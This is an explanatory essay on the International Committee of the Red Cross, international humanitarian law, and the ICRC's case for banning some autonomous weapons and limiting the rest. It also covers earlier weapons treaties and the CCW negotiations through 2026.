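# The Red Cross and the Geneva Conventions as a model for governing autonomous weapons

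## The ICRC, the Geneva Conventions and the law on weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva that protects and assists the victims of armed conflict. It also promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the core of that law. They protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Every state has joined them.

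Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban some autonomous weapons by treaty and to limit the rest. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some writers on AI policy have gone further and proposed a body like the ICRC, or a treaty like the Geneva Conventions, for AI in general. Both ideas rely on the ICRC's reputation, so it helps to know what states have allowed it to do and which parts of the law of war deal with weapons.

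### A private association with public tasks

The ICRC grew out of the work of Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. In his book *A Memory of Solferino* he proposed a relief society in every country and a treaty to protect the wounded. A committee formed in Geneva in 1863 to pursue both aims, and states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. *Governing Armed Conflicts* (Bernard and Quintin, 2021) describes the division of labour that followed, in which states make the law and bear its duties, the ICRC guards and promotes it, and National Societies such as the American Red Cross help their governments carry it out.

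The ICRC is a private body in Swiss law. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) make it an association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, which also covers choirs and sports clubs. Yet it also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to that of an intergovernmental organisation. It has between 15 and 25 members, all Swiss citizens, and the existing members choose new ones. The ICRC treats the single nationality as a safeguard because it prevents foreign governments from putting their own representatives on the committee. However, most of its money comes from governments and National Societies.

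States have given the ICRC tasks by treaty. The broadest comes from its right of humanitarian initiative, which appears in Article 9 of the First, Second and Third Conventions and Article 10 of the Fourth. In a war between states, the ICRC may undertake humanitarian work for the people these treaties protect if the warring parties consent. Article 81 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions, obliges the parties to give the ICRC all the facilities in their power for its humanitarian functions. The ICRC has weaker rights in civil wars. Article 3, which all four Conventions share, allows an impartial body such as the ICRC to "offer its services to the Parties to the conflict" but does not oblige the parties to accept (*The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, ICRC, 2010).

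The ICRC has a much firmer right to visit prisoners of war. Under Article 126 of the Third Convention, its delegates may choose which places of detention they visit, and the detaining power may not restrict how often they come or how long they stay. Their appointment needs the detaining power's approval, but it may refuse a visit only for imperative military necessity, as an exceptional and temporary measure. Article 143 of the Fourth Convention gives similar access to detained civilians. According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), Article 126 recognised a supervisory role that the ICRC already played before 1949, and its access to detainees in wars between states is now customary law. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding, and it binds even states that never signed the treaty.

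The ICRC's part in making new law rests on a different text, the *Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (1986). States helped adopt the Statutes, which are not a treaty, at a conference where governments sit alongside the Red Cross bodies. Under Article 5(2)(c), the ICRC's role is to work for the "faithful application" of IHL and to take note of complaints about breaches. Under Article 5(2)(g), it is to spread knowledge of that law and "to prepare any development thereof". Article 5(3) also lets the ICRC take any humanitarian initiative that suits a neutral intermediary. A proposal for new rules on weapons fits most naturally under Article 5(2)(g), where the word "prepare" leaves the decision with governments.

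### Working methods and limits

The ICRC does most of its work to secure respect for the law confidentially. Its delegates visit detainees, speak to them without witnesses and take their findings to the responsible authority in private. In its 2009 policy document on its mission and work, the ICRC calls this confidential dialogue its traditionally preferred method. If this dialogue fails, the organisation may ask a third party with influence, such as a friendly government or a religious group, to press the case. It denounces violations publicly only as a last resort and under strict conditions. The ICRC needs every side's trust to reach victims, and an authority that expects the delegates' findings to be published has little reason to let them return. Several sources of international law recognise the ICRC's right to abstain from giving evidence.

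The legal work is slower and more public. It draws on what delegates observe in war zones, as the ICRC envoy Balthasar Staehelin (2025) explained in *The Shaping of International Rules on AI and AI Governance*. In the 1950s the organisation published commentaries on all four Conventions as practical guidance on applying them, and it has been revising them since. It launched the *Updated Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* in June 2020. The ICRC usually starts work on a new subject by convening experts. It worked on autonomous weapons for about seven years before asking for a treaty. The notes to its position on these weapons (ICRC, 2021) list reports on the technical, military and legal aspects in 2014 and 2016, papers on ethics in 2018 and on the technology of human control in 2019, a joint study with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2020, and repeated statements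 to the states' own expert group.

The ICRC sometimes drafts the rules itself. After the First World War it pressed for a convention on civilians in enemy hands, and its legal commission prepared a draft of forty articles, which the International Red Cross Conference approved in Tokyo in 1934. States were due to consider the Tokyo Draft at a diplomatic conference in 1940, but the Second World War broke out first. During the war, the ICRC could obtain only a promise from the belligerents to extend the main protections of prisoners of war to enemy civilians interned on their territory. People in occupied countries had little legal protection from deportation, hostage-taking and mass killing beyond a few rules from 1907. The ICRC resumed the project after the war, and in 1949 states adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention, which has 159 articles.

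The case shows the limits of the ICRC's power, since it kept the subject under discussion for decades and supplied a text but could not make governments adopt one in time. The ICRC attends treaty negotiations as an observer, so it may speak and submit papers but not vote. It does vote at the Movement's own International Conference, where Article 9 of the Movement's Statutes gives each delegation, state or otherwise, one vote, but that conference passes resolutions and does not make treaties. ICRC delegates may enter prison camps to visit detainees, but they have no corresponding right to enter an arms factory or examine a weapon's software. The ICRC also cannot punish anyone, and Article 49 of the First Convention and its counterparts in the other three leave the prosecution of serious breaches to states.

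### Where the law on weapons is found

The 1949 Geneva Conventions do not ban any weapons, though many people believe they do. They set rules for the treatment of people in war, with articles on matters such as hospital ships, medical transports, prisoners' food and labour, and the duties of an occupying power. When the ICRC (2024) marked the Conventions' 75th anniversary, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to recommit to them and, separately, to develop new limits on autonomous weapons. A "Geneva Convention for killer robots" would regulate a weapon, so it would be a different type of treaty from the four existing Conventions.

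The law on weapons lies outside the Geneva Conventions themselves, much of it in treaties that each cover a single kind of weapon, such as those on biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and anti-personnel mines (1997). Additional Protocol I contains the general rules. Its Article 35 limits the right of the warring parties to choose their means of warfare and prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Customary law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, describes indiscriminate weapons as those that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires.

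Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. Each state carries out its own, and the Protocol does not require it to show anyone the result.

An army can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully, and a further set of rules governs each attack:

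- **Distinction** (Article 48) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also off limits.
- **Proportionality** (Article 51) forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
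- **Precautions** (Article 57) oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

An object is a "military objective" only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature. A hotel can become one while troops are sleeping in it, and ceases to be one after they leave. Much of the later argument about autonomous weapons concerns this difference, because a machine's instructions are fixed before the attack and the hotel's status can change after that.

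The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, underlies all these rules. Where no treaty covers a case, it leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Each of the 1949 Conventions repeats it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. This makes it a weak legal basis for a ban, though it is still a useful argument for negotiating one.

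### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without human intervention. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

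Navies have used one type of autonomous weapon, the close-in weapon system, for years. It is a rapid-firing gun on a warship that tracks incoming missiles and can shoot at them without waiting for an order, because a human decision would often come too late. An operator watches and can stop it. Most current uses of autonomous weapons are similarly narrow. The targets are missiles, radars or warships, civilians are usually absent, and somebody supervises in real time. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these conditions as they adopt AI for targeting and develop drone swarms.

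The definition does not require AI. The ICRC counts a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets to a human commander. A treaty negotiated on this definition would therefore leave out much of military AI.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that now has 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, and its protocols ban or limit particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. Rules on autonomous weapons could be added as a new protocol. The parties began informal talks in 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss the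 subject and draft text. In 2019 they affirmed that IHL applies to these weapons but left open whether the existing rules are enough.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. A text passes only if no party objects, so a single determined government can hold up all the others. The main military powers take part because nobody can outvote them, and a protocol adopted this way has a fair chance of binding the states that own the weapons. But consensus also causes delay and weakens the wording. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as the supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s.

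### How a new standard spreads among states

If the ICRC can neither vote nor punish, its influence must work some other way. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the most widely used account. It defines a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour and describes three stages that successful norms pass through. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to accept a new standard. Once enough states accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins. This is a cascade, in which governments adopt the norm in quick succession, often without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, conformity with their peers and esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

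Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. From cases like this, Finnemore and Sikkink infer that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. They add that some states matter more than others, and call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For autonomous weapons, the critical states would be the countries that build and field them.

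"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" uses Henry Dunant as one of its main examples of a norm entrepreneur. In the 1860s commanders regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could spare the wounded and those who cared for them and still win, and they needed an organisation to do this. The support of France and Britain was essential to the near-universal acceptance of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. Today hardly anyone disputes in principle that medics should have immunity.

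Finnemore and Sikkink also give the ICRC a part in the second stage. They call it the Convention's "chief socializing agent", which taught soldiers the new rules, gathered information about violations and publicised them. They overstate the publicity, at least for the modern ICRC, which says it goes public only when private persuasion has failed. Its normal practice is closer to training and quiet pressure.

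A larger, acknowledged gap in the theory is that it does not explain why tipping happens or predict when it will, and many new norms never reach that point. The role of the great powers is also disputed. Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, when campaigners and the states leading the effort organise the cascade. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties, but supporters concluded them outside the CCW, so no opponent could block the text.

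## The legal argument for banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest

The ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021. It had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but had left open whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. In 2021 it chose binding law. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, and to place four kinds of limit on all others.

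The proposals have become more exact since then. The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* put them into draft treaty language in March 2024, and the legal position paper of 2025 gave the fullest reasoning. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two paragraphs for the text states were discussing. The main rules remain, but the limits on targets and situations are now stricter and the supervision requirement is looser.

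| Subject | Position of May 2021 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | 2024: users must understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, and also predict and limit its effects |
| Weapons that target people | Ban weapons designed or used to apply force to people | 2024 and 2026: ban weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people |
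| Targets | Limit them, for example to military objectives by nature | From 2024: only military objectives by nature |
| Duration, area and scale | Limit all three | From 2024: also limit the number of engagements |
| Situations of use | Limit them, for example to places without civilians | 2024: avoid concentrations of civilians. 2025: only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Human supervision | Require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | From 2024: require these as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself |

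### Judging the attack in advance

All the rules depend on the fact that the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind people, who must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. With most weapons, a person judges a particular target before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will set it off, or when. The ICRC therefore argues that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every possible strike across the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. It concludes that nobody can do this without tight constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

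This step relies on a contested reading of "attack". Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or only when its sensor finds a target, and whether several strikes make up one attack. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, because no human is left to make the assessment after that. It also points out that the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

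Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", and the United States takes a similar view. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common aim. For instance, an army might send loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, against several radars in an assault on one air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, the army must justify each separately. Otherwise a commander could set the civilian deaths from one strike against the military gain from another.

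### The ban on unpredictable weapons

The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons has the firmest basis in existing law. International humanitarian law already outlaws indiscriminate weapons. Someone who does not know what will trigger a weapon can neither direct it at a military objective nor limit its effects, and the ICRC compares using it to firing blind. Such a weapon is therefore already illegal, but a treaty would make the prohibition explicit and help settle which weapons it covers. A weapon that is predictable at sea may be unpredictable in a city, and using it there would then be an indiscriminate attack even though the weapon itself is lawful.

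The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning after activation, since what it strikes may change, and about swarms that behave unpredictably. The user of a complex swarm would know only the probabilities of its effects, and the 2025 paper concludes that such systems would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But relying on probabilities does not by itself make a weapon indiscriminate, because an artillery crew also knows only the odds of where a shell will land. How widely the outcomes vary and whether anyone has tested the weapon in realistic conditions matter more. The ICRC's own standard is prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which a well-tested system might meet.

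The requirement to explain how the weapon functions goes somewhat further than the customary rule on indiscriminate weapons, which does not require an explanation, so this part of the proposal is closer to new law. Long trials might establish that an opaque system strikes only tanks, even if nobody can say how it recognises them. Its effects would be predictable, but the ICRC's 2024 draft could still ban it. One reason for the requirement is accountability, because investigators need to know why a weapon struck a particular person or object. There is also a civilian parallel, as the ICRC (2019) observed that industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for predictability and reliability.

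### The ban on targeting people

The legal case for this ban is about how people lose and regain protection from attack, which often depends on their intent. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the purpose is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. Surrender also has no agreed form. France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. Sensor data on a soldier putting down a rifle may closely resemble data on one about to shoulder it. The ICRC argues that no general target profile can cover all these cases, and that a person's status can change within seconds, long after the user has activated the weapon.

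The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. This is a weaker claim than saying that every such use breaks the law. The 2025 paper adds an argument, missing in 2021, that an army might violate the prohibition on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors) if it sent out large numbers of these weapons knowing that they could not recognise surrender or injury.

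The ethical case applies however well a machine recognises surrender. In 2021 the ICRC argued that a decision to kill requires human deliberation, because people have moral agency and machines do not. Without that deliberation, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed. A person may also choose not to shoot when the law would allow it.

The ethical argument is hard to confine to weapons that target people, because tanks and warships have crews, and the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack both. The ICRC says the ethical concerns are "most acute" when people are the direct target, but it has acknowledged that attacks on crewed vehicles can raise them too. The legal argument gives a better reason for a separate rule on weapons that target people, since a sensor can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise someone who has stopped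 fighting.

By August 2026 the ICRC had also raised risks beyond the battlefield. Police and security forces might adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire the weapons. These risks support a ban on developing them, since a rule that covered only wartime use would not stop the weapons from spreading.

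### The bus and the limits on targets

Peter Maurer, then ICRC president, launched the organization's 2021 position with the speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, in which he asked listeners to imagine a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 describes a harder case, because the weapon makes no mistake. A civilian bus carries troops for a time but has returned to civilian use when the weapon strikes.

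Suppose that soldiers board a city bus at 8.00 to reach the front. At 8.15 an enemy commander activates a loitering munition and sets it to strike buses of that model along the road for two hours. At that point the bus is a military objective because soldiers are using it. At 8.40 the soldiers get off, and the bus drives back with civilian passengers. At 9.10 the weapon detects the bus by its shape and destroys it. The weapon has not malfunctioned, but the bus's legal status depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike, and by then it was a civilian object.

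Whether the commander broke the law depends on what was foreseeable at 8.15. Anyone could have foreseen that a bus would unload its passengers, so on the ICRC's reading the commander should not have activated the weapon with those settings. A drone pilot tracking the same bus could have seen the soldiers leave and would then have had to call off the attack. A more detailed target profile would not help much, since a bus looks the same from outside whoever is in it.

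A tank on the same road would have been a military objective at both 8.15 and 9.10, which is why the ICRC wants to restrict targets to military objectives by nature. Such objectives are also easier to tell from civilian objects. A weapon that detects a type of submarine by its sound is unlikely to react to a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers may well strike a similar truck carrying refugees. The ICRC claims only that its rule lowers the risk, and a tank's crew can still surrender.

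The rule would have a military disadvantage. It would forbid an autonomous strike on a bus full of soldiers on an empty desert road, even if existing law allowed the attack and the commander had every reason to expect the soldiers to stay aboard. The army would have to use a weapon that a person aims. But commanders could apply the rule without forecasting how people will use each vehicle.

The other limits deal with the same problem. If the commander had activated the weapon for two minutes instead of two hours, the soldiers would almost certainly still have been on the bus. Limiting the area and the number of strikes leaves the commander fewer outcomes to foresee. Keeping the weapon away from civilians makes it less likely that a civilian vehicle triggers it or that bystanders die beside a real target. A person supervising the weapon has a chance to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

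Existing law requires the results that these limits are meant to secure, but it does not contain all the limits. An army may attack military objectives in a city if it respects proportionality and takes precautions, so a rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from all civilians would be new. The ICRC bases its limits largely on how armed forces already use these weapons. It makes a stronger legal claim about supervision, arguing that existing rules on precautions may require an army to use a weapon that allows human intervention instead of one that acts too fast for it, if that is feasible and the ability to intervene would spare civilians.

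### The comparison with mines

A person who lays a mine does not choose who will later step on it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement for the expert group's March 2022 session, called such weapons "victim-activated" and argued that newer autonomous weapons apply force by the same process. The comparison is about who or what triggers the strike, regardless of how advanced the sensor is.

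The law on mines is also a model for the proposed rules. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The CCW's 1996 mine protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some landmines stay active. Most states still considered these rules insufficient for anti-personnel mines, so they banned them in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC wants to divide autonomous weapons in the same way, by banning those that target people and limiting those that target objects.

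The comparison with mines has weaknesses. A simple mine reacts to pressure and may lie in a field for decades after a war, whereas other autonomous weapons may have cameras, a short battery life and an operator who can switch them off. States also banned anti-personnel mines after seeing the casualties, but for most other autonomous weapons the ICRC has to argue from harm it expects.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs (submunitions) over an area, is a more awkward precedent. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC cites this as a model for limiting the scale of an attack and for treating objects differently from people. But in agreeing to the exemption, states also accepted target-sensing technology as a safeguard, at least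 when the targets are objects.

### Objections and replies

Some governments think existing law is enough. According to Defense One (2021), the United States has pushed for compliance with the existing laws of war, and the ICRC acknowledged in its 2021 position that some states considered national measures sufficient. Parts of the ICRC's reasoning support this view. If unpredictable weapons are already illegal, and a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the proposed limits, as the ICRC wrote in 2025, a treaty might add little.

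The ICRC argues that a new treaty is needed because states disagree about what the existing rules require. Each state reviews its own weapons, so two conscientious reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A treaty would give states a shared interpretation, and the ICRC doubts that political commitments would be precise enough or offer any recourse if a state ignored them. This is a good reason to want clearer rules, but a government that interprets the law permissively for military reasons is unlikely to sign a treaty that rules out its interpretation.

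Others, of whom the roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best known, argue that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. Conroy (2024), a panelist at that year's Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, described a version of this argument from a technical briefing there, that autonomous weapons would be more precise than existing ones and would assess a situation faster and more accurately.

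The ICRC replied in 2021 that this argument compares the wrong things. People use both kinds of weapon, so it said the right comparison is between a person who attacks a chosen target and a person who activates a weapon without choosing a specific target. The bus case supports this reply, because perfect aim did not protect the passengers. The ICRC also claimed that autonomous weapons make targeting less accurate. It based this claim on how the weapons work and gave no casualty figures. Soldiers who choose their own targets make mistakes out of fear and exhaustion, and it would take evidence to establish whether they would kill more civilians than a tightly limited autonomous weapon. The answer may differ between a naval battle and a street fight. The proposed rules would still let armies use AI to improve the precision of weapons that people aim.

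Part of the ICRC's case depends on the state of technology. In 2025 it wrote that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret ambiguous gestures. But recognition software is improving quickly, and each improvement weakens a ban that rests on this ground alone. The argument about advance judgement is more durable, because even with better software, the commander at 8.15 would not know who will be on the bus at 9.10. A defender of the weapons could answer that the software might check the passengers at 9.10. The ICRC would call that a technical task and insist that a human must still make the legal judgement. The two sides would then disagree about whether the law requires a human decision or only a lawful result, rather than about accuracy.

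Another difficulty for the ban on targeting people is that IHL allows armies to attack enemy soldiers. The hardest case for the ICRC is an isolated trench line with no civilians for miles. The general argument about risk to civilians doesn't apply there, though some soldiers will still be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC does not claim that present law contains its ban. In August 2026 it wrote of strengthening the legal framework "beyond existing IHL" where necessary, so that a new treaty would do more than restate the old rules.

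The ICRC's case for the ban relies on precedent. States have banned blinding laser weapons and shooting people with bullets that explode in the body, but related weapons for use against equipment remain legal. The ICRC argues that such treaties have balanced military usefulness against humanitarian risk. States did not first have to show that every use of a weapon was unlawful. These precedents show that governments may adopt the ban, but do not oblige them to. The text under discussion in August 2026 left the ban out. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argued for it again.

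The meaning of "unpredictable" has also been a problem. When the position came out, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that if the proposals gained support, debate would turn to what such terms mean. The ICRC's 2024 draft partly addresses this by telling a weapons reviewer to ask what will set the weapon off and whether the user can predict and limit what follows, but it does not specify how much certainty is enough. Armies already apply other imprecise terms in IHL, such as "excessive" and "feasible". But commanders apply those terms to particular attacks, whereas this ban would also determine which weapons a state may develop, so manufacturers would need to know years ahead whether a weapon would be allowed.

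The ICRC has not been consistent about machine learning, where the definition matters most. In one passage of the 2025 paper, it is especially concerned about software whose functioning can change during an attack. In the final list of rules, it omits that condition and names weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable ones. A broad reading could cover an image-recognition system that its developers stopped updating and then tested for years. Negotiators would have to say whether they mean to ban such a system.

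Legal reasoning is most conclusive about particular uses. For example, it can show that a commander may not leave a weapon searching for buses for two hours on a road that civilians use. The legal case for the anti-personnel ban depends on how much risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers is too much, which legal reasoning cannot determine because IHL sets no figure. It also cannot settle whether killing by sensor violates human dignity. The 2025 paper leaves both ethics and the Martens Clause outside its scope, although the 2024 draft would recall the clause in the treaty's preamble as a link between ethics and law. Existing law does not settle these points, so the ICRC has to persuade governments to decide them.

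## What past treaties and the present negotiations show about the ICRC's influence

The ICRC tried to restrict weapons several times before 2021, with mixed results. It played a large part in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but in 2001 it abandoned a plan to judge all weapons by the injuries they cause. States have been drafting text on autonomous weapons since 2024, adopting some of the ICRC's proposals and leaving out others.

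### Blinding lasers and landmines

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a strong beam can also blind a soldier for life. Sweden and Switzerland began pursuing a ban at the International Red Cross Conference of 1986. The ICRC took up the subject in 1989 and by 1991 had held four expert meetings on its technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects. It argued that doctors could not reverse the injury and that soldiers would suffer depression and isolation long after the war, rather than mobilising the public or shaming governments. Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, drew wider attention to the issue, and France and Sweden took up the ICRC's request to put lasers before a CCW review conference.

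The United States opposed the ban at first but became one of its leading supporters. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and the United Kingdom would accept only a ban on weapons designed to blind permanently. States adopted that version in October 1995, before armies had brought such weapons into general use. Armies gave up little because they kept their other lasers.

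Anti-personnel mines were a harder case, because armies had used them for decades and considered them indispensable. The CCW's first rules on mines, from 1980, were weak. The ICRC, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights later published data from field hospitals that showed how many people mines were injuring, and in how many countries. The ICRC then joined a public advocacy campaign for the first time, while still talking to governments in private. It also addressed the military argument with a 1996 study of past wars, which concluded that the mines had limited military value.

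The ICRC had many allies. Human Rights Watch helped found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand organisations soon joined. After the CCW agreed only on partial limits, Canada invited supporters of a ban to negotiate outside it. Only states that endorsed the aim had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. They finished the treaty in 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken it. The ICRC's influence is hard to isolate because so many organisations and governments were pushing for a ban, though its surgeons had evidence that most campaigners lacked.

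### The SIrUS project

The ICRC also tried to turn its surgeons' records into a general test for weapons. The rule against superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering (hence "SIrUS") does not say how much injury is superfluous. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, led a group that used data on war-wounded patients to establish what conventional weapons normally do to the body. In 1997 the group proposed four criteria. A weapon would fail the test if, by design, it did any of the following:

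- caused a specific disease, an abnormal physiological or psychological state, or a specific permanent disability or disfigurement
- killed more than 25% of its victims in the field, or more than 5% of those who reached hospital
- inflicted wounds of the most severe grade in the Red Cross classification
- had effects for which no well-recognised and proven treatment existed.

Critics, many of them American military lawyers, objected that the criteria measured only suffering, when the law requires weighing it against military advantage. The ICRC withdrew the criteria in 2001 and concentrated on encouraging states to review their own weapons.

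The ICRC had medical expertise in all three cases, so expertise alone does not explain why the laser and mine bans succeeded and the SIrUS criteria did not. Each ban dealt with one recognisable weapon, and its supporters had an answer to the military objection. The SIrUS criteria could have condemned weapons that armies relied on, and governments could not tell in advance which ones. Autonomous weapons present a similar difficulty, since engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon and armies want its speed.

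### What studies of the campaigns found

In 2020 two political scientists at universities in Hamburg and Munich compared the laser and mine campaigns with the one against autonomous weapons. They chose lasers and mines because both campaigns succeeded, the first inside the CCW and the second outside it. They examined how each campaign's supporters described the problem, whom they mobilised and lobbied, and where they negotiated.

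The researchers found that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 160 organisations, was lobbying and building alliances much as its predecessors had, but had problems with its message and its venue. People can easily picture blindness or a lost leg, but an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one and leaves no characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" made the subject sound like science fiction. The campaign also relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which better software could undermine. They advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and press the CCW to decide by majority, which the convention allows in theory.

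Both earlier campaigns in this comparison succeeded, so it cannot rule out that failed campaigns used the same methods. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot say which parts of a strategy matter most. They studied the campaigners' strategy, in which the ICRC was only one participant.

In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, whose choices largely determine which causes the rest of a campaign network adopts. For weapons, the main gatekeepers are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. International rule-making followed when they took up small arms, but no comparable process began for depleted uranium ammunition, which they neglected. These cases show only a correlation, and gatekeepers may simply prefer causes that already look winnable.

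Autonomous weapons fit Carpenter's account, but the ICRC was not the most important gatekeeper at the start. Academics founded a committee on the subject in 2009, and the issue gained political attention after Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with bringing the issue to the UN. By the time the ICRC asked for a treaty in 2021, states had been discussing the weapons in the CCW for seven years.

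### From the first talks to a joint appeal

Only 30 CCW parties supported a ban in 2020, but support for binding rules grew after that. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty containing both prohibitions and regulations, a call the ICRC welcomed that year. The proposed treaty shared the ICRC's own two-part structure, though campaigners had also promoted that structure.

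That October the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked political leaders to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Weeks later, 164 states voted for a resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Austria had introduced it with 43 co-sponsors. The ICRC took the vote as a sign of momentum towards binding rules. But the resolution, though it stressed the need to act, did not commit any state to a treaty, so many of the 164 may have wanted something weaker.

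The CCW's parties also gave their expert group a more specific task. Its 2022 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

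### The ICRC's proposals in the drafts

The 18 December 2025 version of the Group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) contains the full provisional wording. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper describes what the July draft report kept and dropped. The Group adopted its final report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, includes the chair's summary of that report.

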